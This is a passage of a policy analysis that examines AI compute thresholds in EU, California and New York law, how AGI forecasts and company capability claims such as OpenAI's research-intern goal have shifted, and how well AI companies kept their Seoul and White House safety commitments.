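|---|---|---|
| Largest known run | Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5 × 10²⁵ | xAI's Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ |
| EU threshold as a share of it | 20% | 2% |
| 10²⁶ as a share of it | 200% | 20% |

When California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, its threshold was about a fifth of the compute used in the largest known training run, as the EU's had been in December 2023. If the largest runs keep growing at the same rate, California's threshold will look as dated in early 2027 as the EU's did in 2025.

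Descriptions of the frontier go out of date even faster than laws. In March 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still described 10²⁶ training operations as above the frontier, although Grok-3 had passed that level the month before, with an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶.

The trend may not hold. In July 2026 the largest training run Epoch AI could estimate was still Grok 4, then a year old. Fivefold annual growth would have produced a run of about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations by then. Either no company had trained a model that large, or those that had did not disclose it. Epoch AI also attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs, which cannot keep lengthening indefinitely. If they stopped lengthening, growth would fall to roughly 5^(2/3), or 2.9 times a year, and each tenfold increase would take 26 months instead of 17. Companies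 could make up the difference by using more chips.

### How many models are above the line

In a count that runs to about the middle of 2025, Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models whose training it estimates took 10²⁵ operations or more. It found 22 others that it thought were probably below that threshold but could not rule out. Only two of the 33, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10²⁶, and Epoch labels the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative.

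These counts are uncertain because companies rarely publish their training compute. Epoch rated nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision, and only one came straight from a developer's announcement. Eight models have no figure. For many of the rest, Epoch inferred compute from test scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size doesn't matter for Grok 4, but it could change whether a model estimated at 1.1 × 10²⁵ has legal duties in Europe.

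In two forecasts from the spring of 2025, the number of models above 10²⁶ grows quickly. Epoch's median scenario has about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ at the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, with the compute of the largest runs growing by a factor of 4.6 a year. For the same dates, its conservative scenario, in which investment stalls, gives about 10 and 61, and its aggressive scenario gives 80 and 528. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 81 models above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, with a 90 per cent interval of 45 to 148. A smooth curve through Epoch's median figures gives nearly 120 at that date, well inside the interval. The paper also projects 165 models above 10²⁵, with an interval of 103 to 306.

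Epoch's forecast is more useful to regulators because it shows which assumptions matter. Even if AI disappoints investors, it projects dozens of models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, so a legislature that wants to cover only a handful will have to raise the threshold in any plausible future.

A regulator's workload could be larger or smaller than these forecasts of model numbers imply. Epoch counts only separate training runs, so it treats DeepSeek's R1, which builds on V3, as the same model as V3. California, however, requires a new public report for each substantially modified version. Both forecasts also leave out models that companies never announce, and Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the EU Act may cover those too. The workload could be smaller because much of the regulator's work is with companies, and one company may own a dozen of the models.

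### Better algorithms

Growth in compute brings more models above a threshold, but better methods let developers build capable models below it. Researchers estimated that, up to 2023, improved algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability in language models to roughly a third each year. OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations by Epoch's estimate. At that rate of improvement, a developer could match it with about 7 × 10²⁴ operations a year later, which is below the EU threshold, and with about 8 × 10²³ after three years.

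In Epoch's 2025 test of its own method, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, trained with 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations, scored as well as a typical model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is enough to put a model over the EU threshold that Qwen fell under. DeepSeek-V2 scored like a model with 4.6 times its compute. Some of this is noise, and Meta's Llama 3 405B scored like a model with less compute than it used. But two models with the same training compute can differ several-fold in the capabilities a regulator would care about.

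*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* points out that better training data and new designs also make models more capable without more compute. So does distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model's own training may use a tiny fraction of 10²⁶ operations.

A fixed compute threshold can cover too many harmless models and miss some dangerous ones in the same year. Regulators therefore have evidence both for raising it as the number of models grows and for lowering it to cover efficient small models that may be dangerous.

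### Work after the main training run

Until 2024 developers improved their models largely by scaling up pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Since then they have put more effort into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and into letting models work through a problem at length before answering. Scores on Epoch's index of general ability have risen by 14 points a year for these "reasoning models" since the first appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. The list of 33 includes OpenAI's o1 and o3 but gives no training compute figure for them, because the extra computation they do when used makes their test scores an unreliable guide to training compute.

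Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the largest runs stopped growing for a while because companies ran short of chips and researchers found more efficient ways to turn computation into performance. The article's forecast was that pre-training would start growing again once new data centres opened, so this may have been a pause.

The California and New York laws add up the compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a company can't stay under 10²⁶ operations by moving work to a later stage of training. But no law in the table counts computation at the time of use. A company that trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then runs ten thousand copies for a month to look for software flaws stays outside SB 53, however much compute the copies use.

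That omission matters more as running models takes less computation. The capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year while computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in November 2026. The same hardware could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. A regulator could in principle count the computation used to run a model, but that amount depends on how customers use the model, and a company cannot know it before training begins.

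### Coverage and harm

Trend data can show how many models a rule covers, how fast that number is growing and roughly when the rule will stop singling out the frontier, but not whether its duties make anyone safer. A model above the threshold might have been just as safe without the law. SB 53's findings state that the main developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, and the law requires them to continue and to report more consistently. Counting published frameworks would therefore overstate the law's effect by including documents that existed before it.

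Studies of English hospitals could use Scotland as a comparison, but every leading AI developer sells in California and Europe, so there is no similar group of companies exempt from these duties. A researcher might instead compare models just above a threshold with models just below it, but there are few of them, their compute is uncertain by a factor of two, and companies choose how large to make them. English ambulance response times clustered just inside the eight-minute limit, and training runs could cluster just under 10²⁶ operations in the same way. Outsiders would not be able to detect this clustering with such rough compute estimates.

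These harms are also rare by definition. SB 53 addresses incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than a billion dollars' worth of property, so several years without one would prove very little. From January 2027, California will publish yearly totals of the less serious incidents that companies must report. Those totals will be useful, although a rise could mean either that more incidents happened or that companies reported them more honestly.

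### Who may change the number

California's Department of Technology must advise the Legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether to change the definitions of "frontier developer" and "frontier model." The department took public comments until June 2026. Only the Legislature can act on its advice.

The text of SB 53 reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) states that the department should prefer definitions that are simple, that companies can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. It should also keep the definition at the frontier. Because the frontier depends on how models compare with one another, the department could follow these instructions by recommending a higher threshold every year, and the law would then stop covering some models whose abilities had not changed. The law also states that models behind the frontier may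 come to pose catastrophic risks, but it leaves them to future legislation.

Earlier versions gave officials more power over the definition. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency update it by regulation. The first drafts of SB 53 gave a similar power to the Attorney General, but lawmakers removed it in September 2025. A California Assembly (2025) committee analysis explains that they narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", so the legislature's own staff recorded the change as a concession. Lawmakers also raised the revenue at which a company counts as large from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The department's yearly recommendations should make later concessions visible too, since anyone can compare them with what lawmakers do.

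The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change the 10²⁵ threshold to keep up with better algorithms or hardware. A change takes effect unless Parliament or the member governments object within three months, which they can extend to six. The Commission can also subject individual models below the threshold to the same duties as those above it. Giving the Commission the power to amend is the only arrangement that can move the threshold in either direction before frontier compute grows tenfold, but it is also harder to police. Because the frontier is always advancing, the Commission could cite progress to justify nearly any increase at nearly any time, including one that companies had lobbied for. To judge an increase, outsiders would need a list of the models it exempted and evidence that those models were safe. It would also help if the Commission kept counting models above the old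 threshold.

A relative threshold would need no revision, and nobody could weaken it quietly. It might cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. In mid-2025, when that run was Grok 4's, the threshold would have been 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Of the 25 models on Epoch's list with a numerical estimate, six would have reached it, two of them barely. In Epoch's median scenario, 11 new notable models fall in that range in 2030, a manageable number for a regulator.

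But whoever enforced a relative threshold would need figures that companies keep secret, and a company starting a run could not know whether a rival was about to raise the threshold. A model trained with as much compute as the largest run would also drop out of coverage about 17 months later, though it would be just as capable as before. Epoch found in October 2026 that the best openly downloadable model was only six to seven months behind the closed ones at hacking. Defenders of relative thresholds can answer that by the time a model falls behind, the people it might be used against have stronger tools. That is plausible for software companies, but much less so for a small hospital or for defense against a biological weapon.

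Tests of a model's abilities would measure the danger more directly than compute does. Both *Training Compute Thresholds* and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* favour compute as a first filter, after which evaluators examine what the model can do. Evaluators can run most of these tests only once the model exists, the tests cost more than calculating compute, and someone must decide which score is too high. In California and New York, the company decides by setting capability thresholds in its own safety framework. If it raises a threshold, it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

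Company size is easier to check because revenue appears in accounts. In California and New York, the heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But revenue is a poor measure of risk, and a laboratory that had raised billions from investors and sold nothing would escape those duties. Dollar thresholds also become outdated. A Michigan bill described in Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* would drop the compute threshold and cover any developer that had spent $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. Epoch estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or more than $100 million a day.

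New York's RAISE Act shows how hard it can be to classify a revision. As first passed in 2025, it covered developers that had spent over $100 million on training compute, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), and a separate provision covered costly distilled models. Governor Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it, objecting that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The amended law uses California's revenue test and has no provision for distilled models. It also cuts the maximum fines by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a company $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3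 million instead of $30 million.

The governor's objection could justify a clearer definition but not a smaller fine. Matching California explains both changes, and companies do benefit from having one set of rules. But it doesn't explain why New York gave up its distillation provision, the only part of any of these laws written for small models that inherit the abilities of large ones.

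## Dated AGI forecasts and company capability goals

Lawmakers who set a compute threshold are guessing how fast AI will advance. Forecasters and company leaders have publicly made the same guess by naming a year. Unlike an outside forecaster, a company can also work to meet its date and, when the date arrives, decide what its stated goal meant.

### AI 2027 and its authors' medians

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI codes better than the best human programmers by March 2027 and superintelligent systems exist by the end of that year. The group has since published each change to its forecasts with reasons, which few forecasters do.

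For the two lead forecasters, 2027 was the *mode*, the single most likely year. Their medians, the years by which they thought the event had a 50% chance of happening, were later. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028. Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030, later than the group's own model's December 2028, because he suspected that the model had left out some causes of delay.

Forecasts of new technology are usually lopsided because the technology can't arrive before the forecast is made, but it could arrive decades later or never. The mode and median of a lopsided distribution differ. Here is an invented forecast, dated April 2025.

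| Year | To end of 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% | 20% | 16% | 12% | 9% | 7% | 31% |

The mode is 2027, but the median is autumn 2029, when the cumulative probability reaches 50 per cent. A forecaster with this view can honestly set a story in 2027 while thinking there is a 75 per cent chance that the event comes later.

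In December 2025 the group, by then called the AI Futures Project, released a new model that put full coding automation three to five years later than the earlier one, mainly because the group now expected less speed-up from AI before coding was fully automated. Kokotajlo's median became late 2029 and Lifland's early 2032. The Guardian reported in January 2026 that the group had moved its forecast for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s, under a headline about an expert delaying AI's possible destruction of humanity. That compared the mode from April with medians from December, while Lifland's own median had moved by about a year and a half, from 2030 to early 2032. The group was partly responsible for the confusion, because it had put the mode in the title of the April forecast and added a note explaining the difference only in November 2025.

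Three months after the new model came out, AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts earlier, putting Kokotajlo's median at mid-2028 and Lifland's at mid-2030. These dates are for the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The main evidence was the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes at a given success rate. Kokotajlo shortened his assumed doubling time for this length from 5.5 months to four.

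He also lowered his estimate of what an Automated Coder would need to do, from finishing three-year tasks 80 per cent of the time to finishing one-year tasks that often, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This shortens his forecast by about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at the new rate. He left the milestone itself unchanged, but this part of the shift rests on his impression of one model.

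By mid-2026 the group's dates had moved slightly earlier again, and it gave most weight to a different measure, *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, thought that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and expected full automation at an uplift of about 20. Growing the excess from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19, or 4.2, doublings, which is 21 months and gives a date of spring 2028. He was struck that forecasts from uplift, time horizons and company revenue gave nearly the same date. Their agreement is weaker support than it looks, because he chose the inputs to all three.

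The group also clarified that its dates assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. If governments do intervene, missed dates will not show that the forecast was wrong.

### Measuring how fast a date recedes

People joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. A simple check can test whether a given series of forecasts behaves like that. If a forecaster's date was M₁ at time t₁ and M₂ at time t₂, then

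delay per year = (M₂ − M₁) / (t₂ − t₁).

A value of 0 means the forecast date has not changed. At 1, the date has moved later by as much time as has passed, so the event is still as far off as it was at the first forecast. Above 1, the event is further off than it was then, and a negative value means the forecaster has moved the date earlier.

Two other series of forecasts cover longer periods. Katja Grace and colleagues have repeatedly asked AI researchers when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events and earn scores, users predict when the first general AI system will be announced. Their median forecast was about fifty years away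 in 2020, 2031 in early 2025 and about 2033 a year later.

| Series | Change in median | Time between | Delay per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, April to December 2025 | 2030 to early 2032 | 9 months | About 2 |
| Lifland, next three months | Early 2032 to mid-2030 | 3 months | About −6 |
| Lifland, whole year | 2030 to mid-2030 | 12 months | About 0 |
| Kokotajlo, first quarter of 2026 | Late 2029 to mid-2028 | 3 months | About −6 |
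| Researcher survey, 2016 to 2022 | 2061 to 2060 | 6 years | −0.2 |
| Researcher survey, 2022 to 2023 | 2060 to 2047 | 15 months | About −10 |
| Metaculus, 2020 to early 2025 | About 2070 to 2031 | 5 years | About −8 |
| Metaculus, early 2025 to early 2026 | 2031 to about 2033 | 1 year | About 2 |

None of the series fits the joke over its full length. Lifland's date moved a year and a half in each direction and ended where it started. However, his first forecast was for a superhuman coder and his later one was for the Automated Coder, a slightly easier milestone, so a strict comparison would show a small delay. Kokotajlo's figure for the first year is less certain. His median for AGI was 2028, and AGI in his sense cannot come before coding automation, so his median for coding automation was 2028 or earlier. By spring 2026 it was mid-2028.

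The check is unreliable over short periods, because converting a three-month change in a forecast to an annual rate multiplies it by four. It also doesn't show whether the forecasters understood the question the same way each time. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave 2047 for machines that can do every task but 2116 for machines that can do every occupation, although occupations are made up of tasks. The Metaculus question requires an AI system to assemble a model car, among other tests, so great progress in mathematics or coding may not necessarily bring the forecast date closer.

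Even a careful forecaster's median tends to move later while the event has not happened. In the invented forecast above, suppose 2027 ends with no AGI and no other news. The forecaster must drop the expired 25 per cent chance and scale up the rest in proportion, which moves the median from autumn 2029 to early 2031. That is a delay of about half a year for each year that passes, and it involves no mistake. If a forecaster believes the chance is 10 per cent in every remaining year, the median is always about six and a half years away, so the delay is exactly one year per year. This is not evasion either. A delay well above one year per year, sustained over several years, is harder to excuse, because it means the forecaster keeps learning that the event is further off than it was at the start.

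The AI 2027 group also compares its scenario with events, and in its second-quarter review it judged that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's speed. At 80 per cent, they fall 0.2 years behind for each year that passes, so the two measures agree if the rest of the plan runs at its original speed. The group's largest error was expecting the public to pay much more attention to AI than a survey found.

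### Forecasts that AI outran

AI forecasts can be too late as well as too early. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI progress. They expected the best AI to score 12.7 per cent on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, by June 2022. It scored 50.3 per cent, roughly the level they had expected in 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a similar question in a 2022 tournament that compared superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, with experts in each subject. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. On this question the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84 (the worst possible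 is 1). One event can't show that either group is poor at forecasting, since things with a 2 per cent chance sometimes happen. Together with the MATH result, though, it suggests that forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve at problems whose answers a computer or examiner can check.

The AI 2027 group may now be underestimating the pace of AI progress. In November 2026, METR reported from an investigation inside Anthropic that the company's models had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before. METR judged that AI's contribution to research was probably most of the reason the faster pace was continuing. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argued that this points to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers, including the AI 2027 group, have projected.

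Her argument starts from the two sources of progress, more training compute and better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double. She widens this to between 2 and 3 times to allow for doubt about how much of the speed-up AI caused. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and that computing power grows no faster than before, labour has to rise by the square of the improvement, which is 4 to 9 times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her estimate to about 10 times. If better models then speed up research further, progress compounds, and a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

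Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report, and she calls the tenfold figure very uncertain. Anthropic staff reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits, but people tend to overestimate how much a new tool helps them. METR also removed from the published version most of the evidence its investigators found most informative, so readers can check Cotra's arithmetic more easily than the finding it rests on. Her extrapolation assumes that the shortage of computing power for experiments does not become a tighter constraint as research speeds up. Even so, the finding that progress doubled came from outsiders with access to the company, which is better evidence than a leader's impression.

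### What company leaders predicted

A company leader's prediction is part forecast and part promotion, since the speaker can influence the result and investors are listening. The dates for the four predictions below have passed. A small change in wording would reverse the verdict on several of them.

| Prediction | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, August 2023: an hour's talk with AI could be like talking to a "generally well-educated human" in two or three years | August 2026 at the latest | Hit |
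| Elon Musk of xAI, March 2024: "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Miss |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI would be "writing 90% of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 | Miss for the world; a hit inside Anthropic, by his account |
| Sam Altman of OpenAI, October 2025: in 2026 its systems "may be able to make small new discoveries" | End of 2026 | Hit |

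By the end of 2025, AI could beat nearly everyone at contest mathematics, but it couldn't reliably complete programming jobs that many skilled people can finish in a full day. Musk's prediction was wrong by any ordinary meaning of "smarter", though he never defined the word.

Amodei gave a number and a date in his prediction about code but did not specify whose code he meant. In October 2025 he said that the prediction had come true within Anthropic and at some of its customers. The chief executives of Microsoft and Google had put the share of their companies' code written by AI at around 30 per cent or less that spring. Most listeners took "the code" to mean code in general, and on that reading he was wrong. Companies change their habits more slowly than models improve, but he was right about what the technology could do for a firm that reorganised its work around it.

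Altman's prediction was unlikely to be wrong because he said only that something small "may" happen. In January 2026 an OpenAI model produced most of the solution to one of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and AI systems settled far more famous problems later in the year. That the prediction came true is therefore weak evidence of his judgement, and how far the results exceeded it suggests that he too underestimated the pace of progress.

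These four predictions are too few, and were chosen too unsystematically, to give a success rate. Calculating one would require collecting every dated prediction by company leaders at the time it was made, as Jiang and colleagues did for emissions targets. Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 is still open. It can at least be judged against a description of a system that matches the intellectual ability of Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks.

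### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI was building its automated research intern, so it could work toward it as well as predict it. It had set an earlier technical goal in 2023, giving itself four years to work out how to control superintelligent AI. Unlike that goal, the intern goal reached its deadline, in September 2026, and OpenAI announced a result.

The wording changed along the way.

| | October 2025 | March 2026 | 6 September 2026 |
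|---|---|---|---|
| Name | "Automated AI research intern" | "Autonomous AI research intern" | "Automated research intern" |
| Work | Not stated | A small number of specific research problems | "Well-defined research tasks" |
| Length of task | Not stated | A few days for a person | "Including" some that take a skilled researcher a few days |
| Human role | Not stated | People set the goals | "Under human direction" |
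| Scale | Hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that run AI | Not stated | Not stated |

Altman introduced the goal in October 2025 in a livestream and a written post. He called it an internal goal in the post and "plausible" in the livestream, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). He offered the later goal, an automated researcher set for March 2028, instead of a date for AGI, a term he called "hugely overloaded". TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* (2025) quotes him as saying that OpenAI would "define what that means" for the researcher rather than try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI.

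OpenAI defined the intern in stages. In March 2026 Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said in an interview that he was looking for a system that people could give tasks that would take a person a few days. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the intern as able to take on problems "by itself". OpenAI called the automated researcher its "North Star" for the next few years and reorganised its research around it. This is some evidence that the goal changed how the company used its people, as a target should, though OpenAI might have made the same choice without a date.

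On 6 September OpenAI declared the goal met "according to our measurements". Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that the company had assessed its own work.

There is a good case that OpenAI met the goal. An intern works under supervision, so "under human direction" fits the ordinary meaning of the word, and Pachocki had said in March that people should remain in charge and set the goals. The length of the tasks did not shrink between March and September, and if anything it grew, since a few days' work for a skilled researcher is more than a few days' work for "a person". Daily work at OpenAI had also changed. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI computation a day, and agents ran for 3.1 working days for every working day of human labour. Traffic fell in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for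 technical help, and one team stopped holding its help sessions. In July, Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human intern for most tasks. He has worked with both, though he is not a neutral judge.

The case that OpenAI softened the goal rests on the word "autonomous", which the company used in March and dropped in September. "By itself" may have been the journalist's phrase, but OpenAI's own announcement reports that, over the previous six months, agents had needed at least one human intervention in more than half of their successful tasks of four to eight hours. The definition includes tasks of a few days, on which agents would probably need more help. The word "including" also means that a single such task would satisfy the definition, however many others failed.

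The figures for how much agents work also don't show what they achieved. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out that 3.1 days of agent work measures how much OpenAI hands over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends a day making no progress adds as much to the total as one that solves the problem. To measure success, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge its researchers' sessions and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and they presumably keep the ones they expect an agent to fail. The excluded sessions and the choice of tasks probably both make the success rates higher than they would be on a random sample of research tasks.

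OpenAI's next report, in November, was less favourable. Agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They did well at monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs models. These results do not contradict the September claim, since finishing fewer than half of such tasks unaided would not disqualify a human intern, but they make the March description hard to sustain.

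OpenAI can fairly say that it met the goal as stated in October 2025, which had almost no content beyond the word "intern", but it has not shown that it met the goal as it described it in March. The delay check gives 0 because the date never moved. A company that would be embarrassed to move its date can still change how much the goal demands, and outsiders will notice only if they have kept the earlier wording. The change in wording does poorly on the conditions from the case histories, because OpenAI announced it along with the result, gave no new information to justify it and decided on it alone. OpenAI can reply that it never promised autonomy in October, and that it published the intervention rate, the best evidence against its own claim, when nobody could have forced it to.

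In an interview summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, Pachocki said that AI now does in a weekend experiments that used to take him a week of coding, but that he would not let it "take the reins and design the whole thing". Designing the whole thing is close to what the 2028 researcher is supposed to do. In March, OpenAI said the researcher would handle problems too large or complex for people, in fields from mathematics to business and policy. Six months later it described a system for deep learning and alignment, the work of making AI act as people intend. The goal may have narrowed, or OpenAI may have been talking to a different audience.

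Results would be a better test of whether AI is speeding up AI research. Gear Live proposes watching whether better models arrive faster than before, which anyone can check from outside. OpenAI's November follow-up lists an index of its models' abilities among the outputs, and METR used a similar index at Anthropic. Such an index would be harder to adjust on the day of the announcement, though it would not show whether a system deserves the name "researcher".

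OpenAI could also say now what would justify missing the 2028 date. On the day it declared the intern goal met, Pachocki published an essay arguing that no company could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. If OpenAI slows down and the researcher arrives in 2029, the delay might be to its credit. But a company that was behind schedule could give the same explanation, so outsiders could recognize a deliberate slowdown only if OpenAI had named in advance the conditions for a pause.

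### When money depended on AGI

Nobody loses money if OpenAI's AI intern is less capable than a human intern. But under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, large payments depended for years on whether and when OpenAI reached AGI, and the two companies had opposite interests in the answer.

Under the original arrangement, OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's rights would not extend to that technology. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from a decision made by its own board. In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement had tied AGI to systems capable of earning about $100 billion in profit. That gave the companies a number to settle disputes, but it measures commercial success, so a very profitable chatbot could qualify as AGI while a system that made scientific discoveries and gave them away could not.

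In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI before it took effect. OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or 2030, whichever came first. The companies did not publish the panel's membership or the test it would apply.

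Suppose OpenAI earned $50 billion a year and paid Microsoft 20 per cent of it. If the panel had reached its verdict a year earlier, OpenAI would have saved $10 billion and Microsoft would have lost the same amount. Each side could have found serious researchers to argue its case, since the same model can count as AGI under one of Chollet's, DeepMind's and OpenAI's definitions and not under another. Unless the companies had first agreed on a definition, even an honest panel would have had to choose one, and that choice would have decided the verdict.

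The April 2026 terms set fixed end dates of 2030 for the payments and 2032 for Microsoft's licence, so neither company has to prove that OpenAI has reached AGI, a claim no court or panel could easily settle. In exchange, OpenAI gave up the ability to end the payments early by reaching AGI, and Microsoft must plan for its rights to expire in 2032 even if progress stalls.

The change also reduced the consequences of claiming AGI. OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" in September 2026, and the remark had no effect on what the company owed. Under the terms that applied from October 2025 to April 2026, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel for a ruling.

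## Company safety commitments with due dates

Customers and investors want the systems that AI companies promise to build, so they soon complain when a company misses a capability goal. A company that is late with a safety policy loses almost no sales. Safety promises are therefore a harder test of whether a public date changes what companies do.

### The Seoul deadline

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of these documents, covers 20 companies, including a few that signed later. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, 12 of the 20 had published a framework, though xAI's was still a draft. Of the other eight, IBM had only summarised its existing rules, Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices, and six had not published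 a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. In December 2025, METR still listed no framework from those six.

At most 11 of the 20 companies (55 per cent) had a finished framework on time. xAI finished late, and 30 per cent had published nothing ten months after the deadline. These results resemble those of corporate climate targets for 2020, which 61 per cent of firms met and 31 per cent let disappear, but with only 20 companies the resemblance could easily be chance.

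Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published safety frameworks when they promised to do so at the Seoul summit. Of the 17 companies that still had to write one, at most eight finished on time.

The timing of the new frameworks is better evidence that the deadline mattered, because it is hard to think of another reason for so many companies to publish at once. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four published frameworks in September 2024. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), more than half of the 12 companies announced theirs in 2025. METR had listed all 12 by March, so at least seven frameworks must have come out in about the first ten weeks of that year.

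### What the companies published

The Seoul signatories had agreed on what a framework should contain, but nobody was responsible for checking the frameworks they produced. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, later assessed all 12 against a stricter standard in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They marked each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

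Low marks are no surprise, since AI companies have not had decades of accidents to learn from, as airlines and nuclear plants have. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most companies could have promised much more without inventing anything. No company scored above 10 per cent on looking for kinds of danger that were not already on its list. The median score for safeguards against losing control of an AI system was 6 per cent.

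These scores measure what companies write down, and a company may do more or less than that. They also depend on judgment. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third. Meta finished one point ahead of Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, a rating project that also looks at companies' research and other conduct, gave DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5.

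The Seoul deadline therefore increased the number of frameworks more than it improved their quality. A company could meet it with a vague document, and several did.

### Promises without a date

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary promises from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. The promises included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and guarding against theft. The White House said the companies were acting immediately, and it set no date for any of the promises.

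Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in the peer-reviewed conference paper *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each of the 16 companies on its own publications up to the end of 2024. The average was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The weakest area was the protection of model weights, the files that contain a trained model, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

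A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence, and the companies had promised public reports on only one of the eight subjects. Companies also have good reason not to describe how they guard their most valuable files, so the 17 per cent probably understates what they do. Some of the 11 companies build few models of their own and have little to steal.

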